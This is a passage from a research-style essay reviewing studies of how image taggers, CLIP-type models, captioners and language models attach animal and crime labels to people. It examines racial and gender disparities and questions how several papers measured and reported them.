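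Blocking a label also stops only that label. A model that still confuses dark-skinned people with apes may apply a broader one instead, such as the "Animals" and "Mammals" labels that Kayser-Bril found. Google could block those too, but then people could no longer search for all their animal pictures at once. That would affect far more people than blocking "gorilla", because far more people own a dog than have photographed a gorilla. With contrastive models such as CLIP, users write the labels themselves, so the developer has no fixed list to edit.

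Zunger's phrase about words to be careful with "in photos of people" suggests a narrower rule of withholding ape labels only from pictures that contain a person. Users could then search for gorillas again. But the rule works only if the software recognises the person, and it may fail to do so when it has mistaken that person for a gorilla.

### Portraits with no tag for a person

In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues measured in 2021 how often image taggers recognise that a picture shows a person. They tested taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, Google, Imagga and Microsoft, and one called Watson, on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. Birhane and colleagues later used the same portraits to test contrastive models. They add that the lighting and resolution are also standardised, and that the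 sitters chose their own race and gender labels from a fixed set of options.

Barlas and colleagues picked out the words each tagger used for people, such as "person", "human" and "people", and counted the portraits that received none of them. Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers labelled all 597 portraits "person". Watson used none of its words for people on one portrait, Imagga on eight, Clarifai on twelve and Google's tagger on 492, or 82%. Google's tagger labelled 85 of the remaining portraits "person" and the other 20 "human".

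They report that higher proportions of women and of Black people did not receive such a tag, and that Black women had the highest error rates. The following rates are calculated from their counts for Google's tagger.

| Group | Portraits | No tag for a human | Rate | Neither a human tag nor "face" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latina women | 56 | 56 | 100% | 0 |
| Asian women | 57 | 56 | 98% | 0 |
| White women | 90 | 86 | 96% | 0 |
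| Black women | 104 | 91 | 88% | 9 |
| Asian men | 52 | 40 | 77% | 0 |
| Black men | 93 | 68 | 73% | 1 |
| White men | 93 | 64 | 69% | 0 |
| Latino men | 52 | 31 | 60% | 0 |

The summary is right about women, 94% of whom received no tag for a human, compared with 70% of men. But it is wrong about Black women, at least for Google, which accounts for nearly all the misses. Black women have the most misses because the dataset contains more of them than of any other group, but their miss rate is the lowest among the four groups of women. The rate is 81% for Black people as a whole and 82% for white people. Imagga's results fit the summary, since five of its eight misses were portraits of Black women, but eight misses are too few to be strong evidence.

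A missing tag is also weaker evidence of dehumanisation than it sounds. The software tagged 482 of the 492 portraits "face", so it had usually detected a face even when it added no word for the person. A tagger is meant to pick out only what is salient, so in a close-up portrait it may have left out "person" in favour of more specific words. If it had more such words for women's hair or clothes, that could explain the gap between the sexes, though Barlas and colleagues did not test this.

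They use "dehumanisation" to mean denying someone's humanness "through an explicit declaration". Of the six taggers, only Clarifai's came close to doing this. It tagged two portraits, both of Black people, as "no person", though it also tagged each one "face". These tags are not dehumanising comparisons, because they don't liken anyone to an animal.

The last column of the table shows that Google's tagger gave ten portraits neither a human tag nor "face", and all ten showed Black people. If the ten had been drawn at random from the 597 portraits, the chance of this would have been about one in 76,000. Barlas and colleagues report the numbers behind this but do not comment on it.

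The narrower rule, withholding ape labels wherever Google's tagger found a "person" or "human", would have covered 105 of the 597 portraits. Adding "face" would have raised that to 587. The ten people still not covered were nine Black women and one Black man, in evenly lit studio portraits that are much easier to read than a snapshot from a concert. These figures are only a guide to Google Photos, which may not use the same model as the tagger.

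## How often contrastive models give people animal labels

Users of a contrastive model such as CLIP write their own labels, so they can include words such as "gorilla" that Google blocked in its photo app. Researchers have done this to measure how often these models label people as animals. Their results range from almost never to nearly three times in four, and most of that range probably comes from differences in how they set up the tests.

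### From similarity to label

To classify a picture, the software puts each label into a short sentence, usually "a photo of a ...". The model then embeds the picture and every sentence, and the software picks the label whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the picture.

CLIP models usually score even a picture and its own caption far below the maximum of 1. Birhane and colleagues report that the curators of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, used a CLIP model to screen pairs from the web and discarded those that scored below 0.3. They lowered the threshold to 0.28 for a later, larger dataset. A score of about 0.3 therefore counted as a good match, and competing labels can have very similar scores.

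The software then converts the scores into percentages. It multiplies each similarity score by a large number (100 in Birhane and colleagues' test) and applies a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each multiplied score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the percentages add up to 100%.

Suppose a portrait has a similarity of 0.25 with "a photo of a person" and 0.24 with "a photo of an animal". Multiplying by 100 gives 25 and 24. Since e^25 is 2.718 times e^24, "person" gets 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 73%, and "animal" gets 27%. Without the multiplication, the split would have been almost even. If the similarities were swapped, the software would have labelled the sitter an animal with 73% confidence. A gap of 0.05 between the similarities would have given the higher-scoring label more than 99%.

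The 73% is the label's share among those on the list, not the chance that it is correct. If the list contained only "gorilla" and "chimpanzee", those two labels would add up to 100%, even for a photograph of people.

### OpenAI's test of CLIP in 2021

OpenAI tested CLIP soon after introducing it. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) had a large version of the model classify 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs from Flickr, using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). They chose the crime and animal labels for their potential to demean people, so the list is unlike one that someone would use to sort ordinary photographs.

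CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures a non-human label. The rates differed greatly by race.

| Race in FairFace | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces received a non-human label almost twice as often as faces in the next-highest group. With the two columns added together, CLIP gave one of the seven demeaning labels to nearly the same share of Black (30.8%), white (30.4%) and Indian (32.0%) faces. But almost half of the demeaning labels on Black faces were non-human, compared with less than a fifth of those on white faces, a difference the totals don't show.

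The model also gave a non-human label to about 14% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under. Agarwal and colleagues suspected this was partly because the list had labels for men and women but none for children, so they added "child" and ran the test again. The share of pictures given a crime-related or non-human label fell from 30.3% to 2.3% for children aged 0 to 2, from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for ages 10 to 19. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

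One extra word can do this because softmax scores each label relative to the others on the list. In an invented example, a baby's picture has a similarity of 0.21 to "animal" and 0.20 to "white man". With only these two labels, "animal" gets 73%. If "child" is added with a similarity of 0.25, it gets about 98%, and "animal" drops below 2%, even though the model and the picture's similarity to "animal" have not changed.

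Agarwal and colleagues call this choice of labels "class design" and argue that it is a key factor in how a model's biases appear. Their figures support that for children. For adults, the list already contained fitting labels, and the model still assigned demeaning ones about 15% of the time. We also can't tell how much adding "child" would have reduced the 14.4% for Black faces, because the new figures are given only by age and combine crime-related and non-human labels.

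### Ape and monkey labels on cropped faces

*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reported far higher rates. The Meta team used Casual Conversations, two sets of videos of some 8,500 people who had stated their own age and gender. They cropped faces from the videos and gave them to three versions of CLIP and to BLIP-2, a later model also trained to write captions.

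Averaged over the models, 72.9% of the faces with the darkest skin received what the team calls a harmful label association, compared with 21.6% of those with the lightest. For BLIP-2 alone, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. The test cannot show that these models mistook most dark-skinned people for animals.

The labels came from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test with 1,000 categories, such as dog breeds and household objects. Hazirbas and colleagues added "people" and "face", the only two labels they class as human. They marked twenty labels as harmful: eighteen kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". Cropping the images removed clothes, hands and furniture that would have helped a model recognise a person or given it another object to label.

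The scoring rule raised the numbers further. Hazirbas and colleagues looked at each model's five best labels and counted a prediction as harmful if most of the five were on their list. "People" and "face" could fill only two of the five places. If a model ranked "people" first, "face" second and three monkey labels after them, the rule would have counted the prediction as harmful even though the top two labels were correct. An appendix shows that harmful labels sometimes came first, so the rule did not create the whole problem. The rates still don't measure how often errors occur in use, since a photo app normally works with whole photographs, has better labels for people and doesn't display its fifth-ranked label.

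The gap between skin tones is harder to dismiss, because every face went through the same cropping, labels and scoring, and monkey labels still took several of the top five places much more often for dark skin. Poor lighting might explain some of this, but the models gave 245 of 5,566 people a harmful label in every one of their videos, which suggests that the models were responding to something about those people's faces and not only to flaws in individual recordings.

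Hazirbas and colleagues also conclude that progress on standard tests does not reduce the disparity, because BLIP-2 outperforms CLIP on those tests but has a larger ratio between the rates of harmful labels for dark and light skin, about 7 to 1. That conclusion depends on measuring the disparity as a ratio. Despite its larger ratio, BLIP-2 gave harmful labels less often than average to both groups, and the difference between them was 38 percentage points, compared with 51 on average. Whether women or men received harmful labels more often also depended on the model. One version of CLIP gave them to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men (the team counted transgender and non-binary people separately), while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

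People who wore face masks or glasses received far fewer harmful labels. Hazirbas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on the features these items cover, such as the nose and mouth. A simpler possible explanation is that ImageNet includes labels for masks and sunglasses, which give the model a fitting label for these images, much as "child" did for the babies in OpenAI's test.

CLIP treats "face" as a mainly human label, although monkeys have faces too. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compares the embeddings of phrases about faces in two versions of the model. In the smaller version, "a face" had a similarity of 0.946 with "a human face" and 0.917 with "an animal face", though "a face-like pattern" was very slightly closer to "an animal face".

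### Eight labels and 597 portraits

Birhane and colleagues used a much shorter list of eight labels, made up of the seven demeaning ones from OpenAI's test and "human being". They tested 14 models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces CLIP, on the 597 studio portraits that Barlas and colleagues had used to test image taggers. The models were trained on either 400 million or 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION.

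The scores for the four non-human labels were close to zero in every model. The paper's summary states that they decreased as the training data grew, but they were already too low to decrease by much. Only one of the three model designs compared shows any change in these labels. Its scores fell by 1.1 percentage points for "gorilla" among Black men, 0.96 for "orangutan" among Black women and 1.8 for "chimpanzee" among Latina women. Each drop is equivalent to one portrait, since the groups contain 93, 104 and 56 portraits respectively.

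In one sentence of their results, Birhane and colleagues write that the models assigned the portraits to the "non-human offensive classes". This contradicts the first sentence of the same paragraph, the summary and the figures. They may have meant the labels they call "human offensive", which are "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". A reader who quoted the sentence alone would report that these models labelled people as apes, which they hardly ever did.

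The results for crime-related labels were different. In the largest design, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77% when the training data grew to 2 billion pairs. The share rose from 2% to 71% for Latino men, from 8% to 61% for white men, and from 0% to 29% for Asian men. In the two smaller designs, the share fell for nearly every group, but from very high levels. One of these designs had labelled more than 99% of the Black men "criminal" when trained on the smaller dataset.

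For men, the rise in "criminal" in the largest design was partly a switch from one crime-related label to another. With the bigger dataset, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points for Black men, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by about one. Nearly as many Black men therefore received a crime-related label as before. For white women, "human being" fell by 56 points as crime-related labels replaced it, a change that a chart of "criminal" alone greatly understates.

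Birhane and colleagues also misreport OpenAI's result. They write in their introduction that CLIP had about a 14% chance of giving a Black person's picture one of the seven demeaning labels, including "thief" and "criminal". The 14% covers only the four non-human labels, and the figure is about 31% when the crime-related ones are included. The error makes OpenAI's model look less harmful than it was. It also obscures how much the two results differ, since animal labels were common on Black faces in OpenAI's test and nearly absent in Birhane and colleagues' test.

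### Why the rates disagree

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) reports a near-repeat of OpenAI's test, using the same 21 categories on 10,954 FairFace portraits with two sizes of CLIP and four OpenCLIP models. Five of the six models gave non-human labels to 0% of the portraits and the other to 1%, rounded to whole numbers.

| Study | Pictures | Labels that name people | Animal labels | What counts | Result |
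|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10,000 faces of all ages | 17 of 21 | 4 | Best label | 4.9% |
| Hazirbas and colleagues | Faces cropped from videos | 2 of about 1,000 | 20 | At least three of the best five | 21.6% for the lightest skin, 72.9% for the darkest |
| Birhane and colleagues | 597 studio portraits | 4 of 8 | 4 | Softmax score and best label | Near 0 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues | 10,954 faces | 17 of 21 | 4 | Best label | 0% to 1% |

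The label set explains much of the difference. In Birhane and colleagues' test, when a model did not match a portrait with "human being", it picked from three other labels, such as "criminal" and "suspicious person", which are demeaning but still describe people. Hazirbas and colleagues' list had no such labels, so a face that did not match "people" or "face" could only be labelled as an object or an animal.

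The results also depend on the pictures. FairFace includes babies, whom OpenAI's original labels fitted badly, whereas the sitters for the studio portraits had consented and been paid. Those portraits also show a grey T-shirt below a neutral face, which gives the model more evidence of a person than a tight crop does. A plain, frontal portrait of someone who isn't smiling also looks rather like a police photograph. That may be one reason "criminal" scored so well, though it wouldn't explain why it scored higher for Black men than for white men in the same shirt.

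Al Sahili and colleagues found almost no animal labels where Agarwal and colleagues found 4.9%, and neither the labels nor the type of picture can explain the difference. Al Sahili's team included a version of CLIP with the same design as the one Agarwal's team tested. It gave 13% of the portraits a crime-related label, which fits well with OpenAI's 16.5% for men and 9.8% for women, so they reproduced the crime-related result but not the animal one.

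Small differences in procedure may be responsible. Agarwal and colleagues do not give the exact sentences they put the labels in, and the two teams may have cropped or resized the faces differently. Al Sahili and colleagues tried three wordings, including "a photo of a" and "portrait of a", on a second set of pictures. They report that the average difference between similarities changed by no more than 0.02 and conclude that the wording hardly matters. That may be right for their comparison of models, but the wording can matter a lot for a single face, because a shift of 0.02 turns an even split between two labels into roughly 88% to 12%.

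OpenAI's 14.4% for Black faces is a historical result about one model and one procedure, not the rate at which contrastive models in general liken Black people to animals. The later result from Al Sahili and colleagues does not cancel it, because they give the non-human rate for all faces together. Even if that rate rounds to 0%, the errors could still fall mostly on one group. Hazirbas and colleagues found a large gap by skin tone in their test, which is a reason to want the rate for each group.

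Researchers can also start with a word and find the faces that a model matches to it most closely. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, did this with 374 words and the FairFace pictures. When they searched for "terrorist", CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men. This method reveals associations that classification can miss, because the word doesn't have to beat other labels. For the same reason, it can't measure how often a model would give people that label. A search for "gorilla" among only human faces would return people even if the model never confused a person with an ape.

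### A neuron for dark-skinned people and gorillas

Other evidence comes from a model's neurons, small units that each produce a number that is high for some inputs and low for others. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined what makes the neurons in one version of CLIP produce high numbers. They collected the pictures that produced the highest numbers for a neuron and used software to create images that pushed the number as high as possible.

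Many neurons responded to a theme rather than a shape. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. According to OpenAI's post about the research, another, number 1257, responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, which the post compares to earlier photo-tagging incidents. The post also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism.

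This version of CLIP uses one neuron in representing both dark-skinned people and gorillas. This does not show that the model confuses them, because other neurons may easily separate them. CLIP also has a neuron that responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which does not mean that it cannot tell them apart. The post does not establish whether neuron 1257, the one shared by dark-skinned people and gorillas, responds to something as simple as a dark face or to the racist comparison as people have made it in captions and jokes on the web.

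The neuron can't directly explain the 14.4%, because Agarwal and colleagues tested a different version of CLIP. OpenAI has released the version that contains it, so outside researchers could set the neuron's output to zero and check whether the model gives Black faces ape labels less often. Even a clear drop would not prove that the association was gone, since a model can also spread a concept over many neurons. For example, CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but OpenAI's team never found a San Francisco neuron.

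### What is known about newer models

All the models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier. They still matter because developers have built parts of CLIP into other systems. Hamidieh and colleagues mention two of these systems, LLaVA, a chat model that accepts pictures, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. More recent contrastive models learned from different data, so the rates from these tests may not apply to them.

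Al Sahili and colleagues say they did not test newer types such as SigLIP, a family of contrastive models from Google. In a second study, *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested four multilingual models, including SigLIP-2, in ten languages. SigLIP-2 inherited the associations with crime from its English counterpart and strengthened them in Xhosa, a language with few captions to learn from. The study's main measure is how unequally a model treats different groups, which does not show how often the model gives people animal labels.

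*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports the widest recent test, which measured how far 194 models, including SigLIP2 and others trained on newer datasets, rely on misleading clues. One task was to classify celebrities as blond or not blond. Blond men are rare in that collection, so a model that relies on gender does badly with them. Another task was to identify a type of car against a background that suggested the wrong answer, such as a pickup truck in a city street. For each task, the researchers recorded accuracy on the group of pictures with the worst results.

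Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but size was almost unrelated to results on the car task. When Sarridis and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on the hair task in 16 of 26 cases. Training data made more difference. On the car task, models trained on about 2 billion carefully selected pairs averaged 78.7% for the worst group, against 54.1% for models trained on a slightly larger unfiltered collection.

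A model could do well on tests involving hair and cars but badly on ape labels, or the reverse. The results still undermine the assumption that bigger models are free of the problem, and they suggest that a developer who wants to reduce it should look at the training data first. No published study appears to report how often the contrastive models of 2025 and 2026 give people animal labels, or whether Black people receive them more often. Sarridis and colleagues ran all 194 models on a single graphics card, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. A useful repeat of OpenAI's test would report the non-human labels separately for each race and age group, and would run the label list both with and without "child".

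## Animal words in captions

Google removed words for apes from its photo app's list of labels. A developer cannot keep those words out of captions in the same way, because a captioning model can use any word it has learned.

A tagger can list everything it detects, but a caption includes only what seems most important, and Wang and colleagues point out that this choice can differ between groups of people. For example, a system might mention a paintbrush only when a light-skinned person is holding it. The caption "a dirty man with a dog" also applies "dirty" to the man, which the separate tags "man", "dog" and "dirty" do not. A caption can liken people to animals without using an animal noun, as when it describes a crowd at a buffet as "grazing".

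### Tracing the word to its source

Suppose a system captions a photograph of a railway porter "a mule carrying a trunk". The word "mule" may come from the vision part, from the language part (mules often carry things in the text it learned from), or from training captions in which people called porters mules.

Wang and colleagues trace such errors by comparing four descriptions of the picture: labels and captions from people, and labels and a caption from the system. If the system's labels are correct, its vision part didn't cause the error. If the human captions don't mention a mule either, Wang and colleagues conclude that the system is at fault.

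Even if the captions people wrote for this photograph contain no animal words, the rest of the training data could still be the source of "mule". The model learned from many captions at once, and people may have written "porter" for this photograph and "mule" for a hundred others.

The comparison also relies on software that matches words by looking up their meanings in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. The software usually picks a word's most common meaning, so it treated "controller" as a kind of accountant, though in a photo caption the word usually refers to part of a games console.

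### Demeaning words in VinVL's captions

Wang and colleagues tried their methods on VinVL, then the top-ranked captioning model. They used 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions. COCO is a collection of Flickr photographs, each with five captions written by paid online workers, while the captions in Conceptual Captions come from alt-text. They then searched the captions for words on two lists, one of WordNet's offensive terms for people and one of adjectives used to judge people.

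Many words are offensive in only one of their senses, so the team counted in three ways. The lower bound includes a word only if all its senses are on a list, the central estimate includes it if its most common sense is listed, and the upper bound includes it if any sense is listed.

| Captions with a demeaning word | Lower bound | Central estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, COCO | 0 | 0 | 977 |
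| People, COCO | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| VinVL, Conceptual Captions | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| People, Conceptual Captions | 11 | 37 | 662 |

(The paper assigns the last row to COCO too, evidently by mistake.)

For VinVL on COCO, the count could range from 0% to 5.6% of the captions, depending on what the words meant. Even the central estimate can mislead. It includes a caption describing "a crazy clown", where "crazy" may be accurate, though it would be an insult in other contexts.

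VinVL used fewer demeaning words than people did, probably because its captions were less varied. Training favours the most likely sentence, which means many photographs can get the same caption, such as "A person playing tennis." The comparison on COCO may also make the system look better than it is, since people wrote five captions for each picture and so had more chances to write something rude. On Conceptual Captions, which has one caption per picture, the gap is only 37 to 28. Researchers were already working on more varied captions, which could bring back rare words, including insulting ones.

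These figures are historical and do not measure animal comparisons. The central estimate excludes "monkey" because the word's most common sense is the animal, not an offensive term for a person. The caption "A monkey on a swing" therefore passes as clean even if the picture shows a child. Adding "monkey" to the list would not help much, because the search would then flag every correct caption of a monkey. Finding the error requires checking the caption against the picture.

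Wang and colleagues have two other measures that do this. One flags words that the picture doesn't support, so it would catch a monkey that no human label mentions. It also catches many other words. It flagged 65% of VinVL's COCO captions, some only because they said "street" where the human label was "road". Wang and colleagues call the figure an upper bound and don't report how many of the flagged words were animals.

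The other measure counts captions with any of four insults that have a known history: calling Black men boys, calling women girls, wrongly mentioning a weapon in a picture of a Black person, and calling Black people animals. The count was 27 for VinVL's captions for COCO, 45 for its captions for Conceptual Captions, and 178 for the human captions for COCO. "Girls" was the most common of the four. The paper gives no separate figure for animals, so by this measure VinVL called Black people animals in at most 27 captions for COCO and 45 for Conceptual Captions. The rate among pictures of Black people could still be substantial, because the collections contain far fewer pictures of Black people than of women.

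The team also checked whether VinVL left people out of its captions, much as Google's tagger had failed to add "person" to most portraits. The omission rate differed by 1.1 percentage points between people with darker and lighter skin, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Slurs and hateful text in training data

A model can learn a dehumanising comparison from data that contains no animal words. One example is 80 Million Tiny Images, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collection that sorted small pictures into about 75,000 categories. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found that the categories included ethnic slurs. Gizmodo Australia reported that more than 1,750 pictures were labelled with one slur for Black people. According to an article from The Register, which Seenthis reproduces in part, the pictures under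 that slur showed both Black people and monkeys. A classifier trained on those pictures would learn to put Black people and monkeys in the same category.

In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), MIT explained that software had collected the pictures automatically, using nouns from WordNet. WordNet's offensive terms became labels this way, which could happen without anyone at MIT intending it. Wang and colleagues later used the same terms to search for insults. MIT apologised, withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. It did not try to clean the data by hand, partly because the pictures were only 32 pixels wide and people can have trouble recognising what such small pictures show.

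Alt text brings in similar material on a larger scale. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found racist slurs and stereotypes in the LAION-400M collection. Some harmless pictures had offensive text attached. The curators' CLIP filter did not prevent this, because it checks whether CLIP scores a text as matching its image, not whether the text is decent or true.

To demonstrate the problem, the three researchers gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins and two captions they had written. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. With the curators' threshold of 0.3, the filter would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. This example shows that the filter can fail, but not how often. If a version of CLIP associates dark-skinned faces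 with apes, the filter could favour a racist caption in the same way.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million alt-text captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a larger English collection. It flagged 0.30% of the first sample and 0.34% of the second as probably hateful, targeted or aggressive. At those rates, the full collections would contain about 1.2 million and 8 million such captions. Removing sexually explicit pictures did not remove all the hateful text, because some of the worst captions accompanied inoffensive images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, later ran the same detector on nearly all of the smaller collection and found similar results.

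Like a word list, the detector checks only the text, so it could pass "a monkey in a suit" as harmless under a photograph of a Black politician. The true rate of animal comparisons could therefore be higher or lower than these rates, because the detector will miss some of them and most of the hateful captions it counts probably don't mention animals.

There is good evidence that models learn gender bias from such captions. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often about 2,600 words, such as occupation names, appeared with pictures of men or women. These counts explained roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in gender bias across the words, both in CLIP models trained on the collection and in an image generator trained on similar data. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. It is reasonable to expect models to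 learn racist animal comparisons in the same way, but nobody has measured this here.

Chat models learn from captions too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) examined the 558,000 captions used in the first stage of training LLaVA. Their detector flagged 892 captions, or 0.16%, as toxic. They removed 7,531 image-caption pairs, which included these captions and pictures that other software had judged unsafe. They did not test whether a model trained on the remaining pairs writes fewer insults.

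Some developers now replace alt text with captions from another model, which should remove many crude insults. However, *TextTeacher* (2026), which describes a way to train vision models with generated captions, warns that the captioning model's biases could spread to the new model and be hard to detect there. The paper does not measure this risk.

### Descriptions for blind users

According to Wang and colleagues, researchers most often justify work on captioning by its value to blind people. Many online images do lack descriptions. Birhane and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which even reputable, busy websites had alt text for only about half their images, and only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets had any. But the captions used to train models are not well suited to this purpose. Wang and colleagues note that COCO and Conceptual Captions leave out people's names and include phrases such as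 "picture of", both contrary to the usual advice on alt text.

A sighted person who sees the AI-generated caption "a monkey on a swing" under a photograph of a Black child can recognise both the mistake and the insult, but a blind person who hears the same words may believe that the picture shows a monkey. She may guess that something is wrong if she is looking through photographs of her own family, but she has little reason to doubt a caption on a stranger's page.

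This is awkward for a definition that depends on how a reader interprets the output. The blind listener doesn't take the sentence as a put-down, because she doesn't know that it describes a child. The comparison probably lies in the pairing of picture and words, which anyone with access to both can recognise. But the description omits the child, and the listener can't report the error as Jacky Alciné reported his. Wang and colleagues chose to study harm to the people in the pictures, not to those who, like this listener, receive the captions.

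### Chat models that describe photographs

Girrbach and colleagues produced the largest recent collection of machine-written descriptions of people. They had InternVL3-8B, an openly available chat model that accepts images, describe nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M. They used software to draw a red frame around each person and instructed the model to give objective details in plain, scientific language.

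Words related to crime appeared in 0.1% to 0.3% of the descriptions, depending on the group. They were nearly three times as common for men as for women, and twice as common for people whom another model had labelled Middle Eastern as for those it had labelled white. Some of these words were harmless, such as those printed in the picture. Girrbach and colleagues credit the model's post-training with limiting slurs and hate speech. That is plausible, but they did not compare the model with a version without this training, and the sober instructions may also have helped.

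They did not count animal words, and there seems to be no recent published rate for how often chat models use them for people in photographs. The low rate of crime words can't be used as an estimate. Even 0.1% of 200 million descriptions would be 200,000, and one caption that calls a Black child a monkey is worse than many that mention a robbery. The descriptions are public, so other researchers could search them for animal words, but they would have to check the pictures too. In a sample of 200 images, 10% had a frame around something that wasn't human, so "gorilla" might sometimes be correct.

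Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, tested whether stereotypes persist when a chat model describes a picture made by another model. They had image models from Google and OpenAI alter each of 1,002 computer-generated faces to look like a member of a given racial group who was either gay or straight. The companies' models then wrote short character sketches from the altered pictures, without being told how they had been altered.

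The 28,472 sketches repeated familiar stereotypes. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the faces altered to look gay, and soccer for those altered to look straight. Yet the models consistently refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether a person in a single picture was gay. Because each pair of pictures came from the same original face, the difference in jobs must have come from what the image models had changed. The surnames are weaker evidence. Faces altered to look Asian often received names such as Chen and Tanaka, but a model might also choose those names for an ordinary photograph of an East Asian person.

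Datta and colleagues do not report any animal comparisons, and a model has more room to invent when asked for a character in a novel than when asked for a caption. An animal comparison could still arise in the same way. If an image generator gave the people of one country heavy, ape-like faces, a second model asked only to describe the picture might compare them to apes.

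## How language models link peoples with animals

If a language model that works only with text links a people with an animal, it learned the link from what people have written, sometimes with no insult intended. A captioning model, by contrast, may call a child a monkey because it has misread a photograph.

### From web text to a sentence

In a hypothetical port, newspapers wrote for a century that families from the river delta "swarmed" off the ferries and "nested" in the dock quarter. A library puts the papers online, and a developer collects them with billions of other pages to train a language model. Each sentence that uses such verbs for the families adjusts the model slightly, and after enough of them "delta families" makes "swarmed" more likely, although no reporter ever called the families insects.

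Suppose the trained model gives "swarmed" a 2% chance after "The delta families" and a 0.2% chance after "The hill families". In a thousand generated stories that contain each phrase once, "swarmed" will follow the first phrase about twenty times and the second about twice. The prompt also matters, since a request for a story about overcrowded docks will produce the verb more often than a request for a recipe.

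Plenty of online text likens people to animals. *A Computational Analysis of the Dehumanisation of Migrants from Syria and Ukraine* (2024), a study of Slovene news, cites research that found vermin metaphors particularly common in online posts hostile to immigration. *When People are Floods* (2025) found that social media posts about immigration received slightly more likes and retweets than comparable posts when they used parasite metaphors, and slightly more retweets when they used vermin metaphors. Other animal metaphors made no clear difference. Each retweet can add another copy of the metaphor for models to learn from, unless developers remove duplicates.

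Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024) collected passages from film subtitles and political web forums for *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*. Two annotators labelled 918 passages and agreed that 55 were dehumanising. Animal metaphors were the most common form of dehumanisation, appearing in 23 of the 55. The passages are not a fair sample of the web, because the team selected them with keywords that included animal names.

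Post-training makes insulting sentences less likely, but it doesn't necessarily remove the association behind them. A model can learn to avoid a comparison in the situations its post-training covered and still make it elsewhere. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small test of three models, using 15 pairs of matched sentences, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. The models usually answered "unlikely" for both versions when asked about the likelihood of trouble. But they also inferred from the African American English versions that the speaker had little formal education or came from the working class. The study did not compare the models with versions that had no post-training, so post-training may not be the reason the answers about trouble were the same.

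### The animal's reputation

To produce an insulting animal comparison, a model must associate a people with an animal and that animal with an unflattering trait. For example, delta families may appear beside eels in thousands of texts because they fish for eels. Calling these families eels demeans them only if people also think of eels as slimy or sly.

In *Are Horses Always Strong and Donkeys Dumb?*, Anas, Nadeem and colleagues tested the contrastive model CLIP for such associations. They used CLIP itself to remove pictures with people, captions or strong emotions, which left about 21,000 pictures of 21 kinds of animal. They had the model score every picture against phrases such as "an image of a wise animal" and counted how many of each kind were among the 100 best matches for each phrase. If CLIP had no such associations, each kind would account for about five of the 100.

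Some of the results match familiar reputations. Owls took 40 places for "wise", snakes 25 for "violent", monkeys 58 for "foolish", donkeys 60 for "dumb" and dogs 79 for "faithful". But squirrels came second for "wise" with 35 places, and lions took only four for "violent", slightly fewer than expected by chance. When the team tried "weak", CLIP favoured frail or sickly-looking animals, including lions. The model was evidently responding partly to how the animals looked, so the counts don't measure reputation alone.

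The test covers only the link between animals and traits, because Anas and colleagues had removed the pictures of people. Still, it suggests that a model which linked some people with monkeys might already link monkeys with foolishness. A model could also produce a comparison that nobody had written. If its training text associates both a people and rats with dirt, it might compare that people to rats. This is plausible, but a separate experiment would be needed to show that it happens.

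### The "vermin" vector

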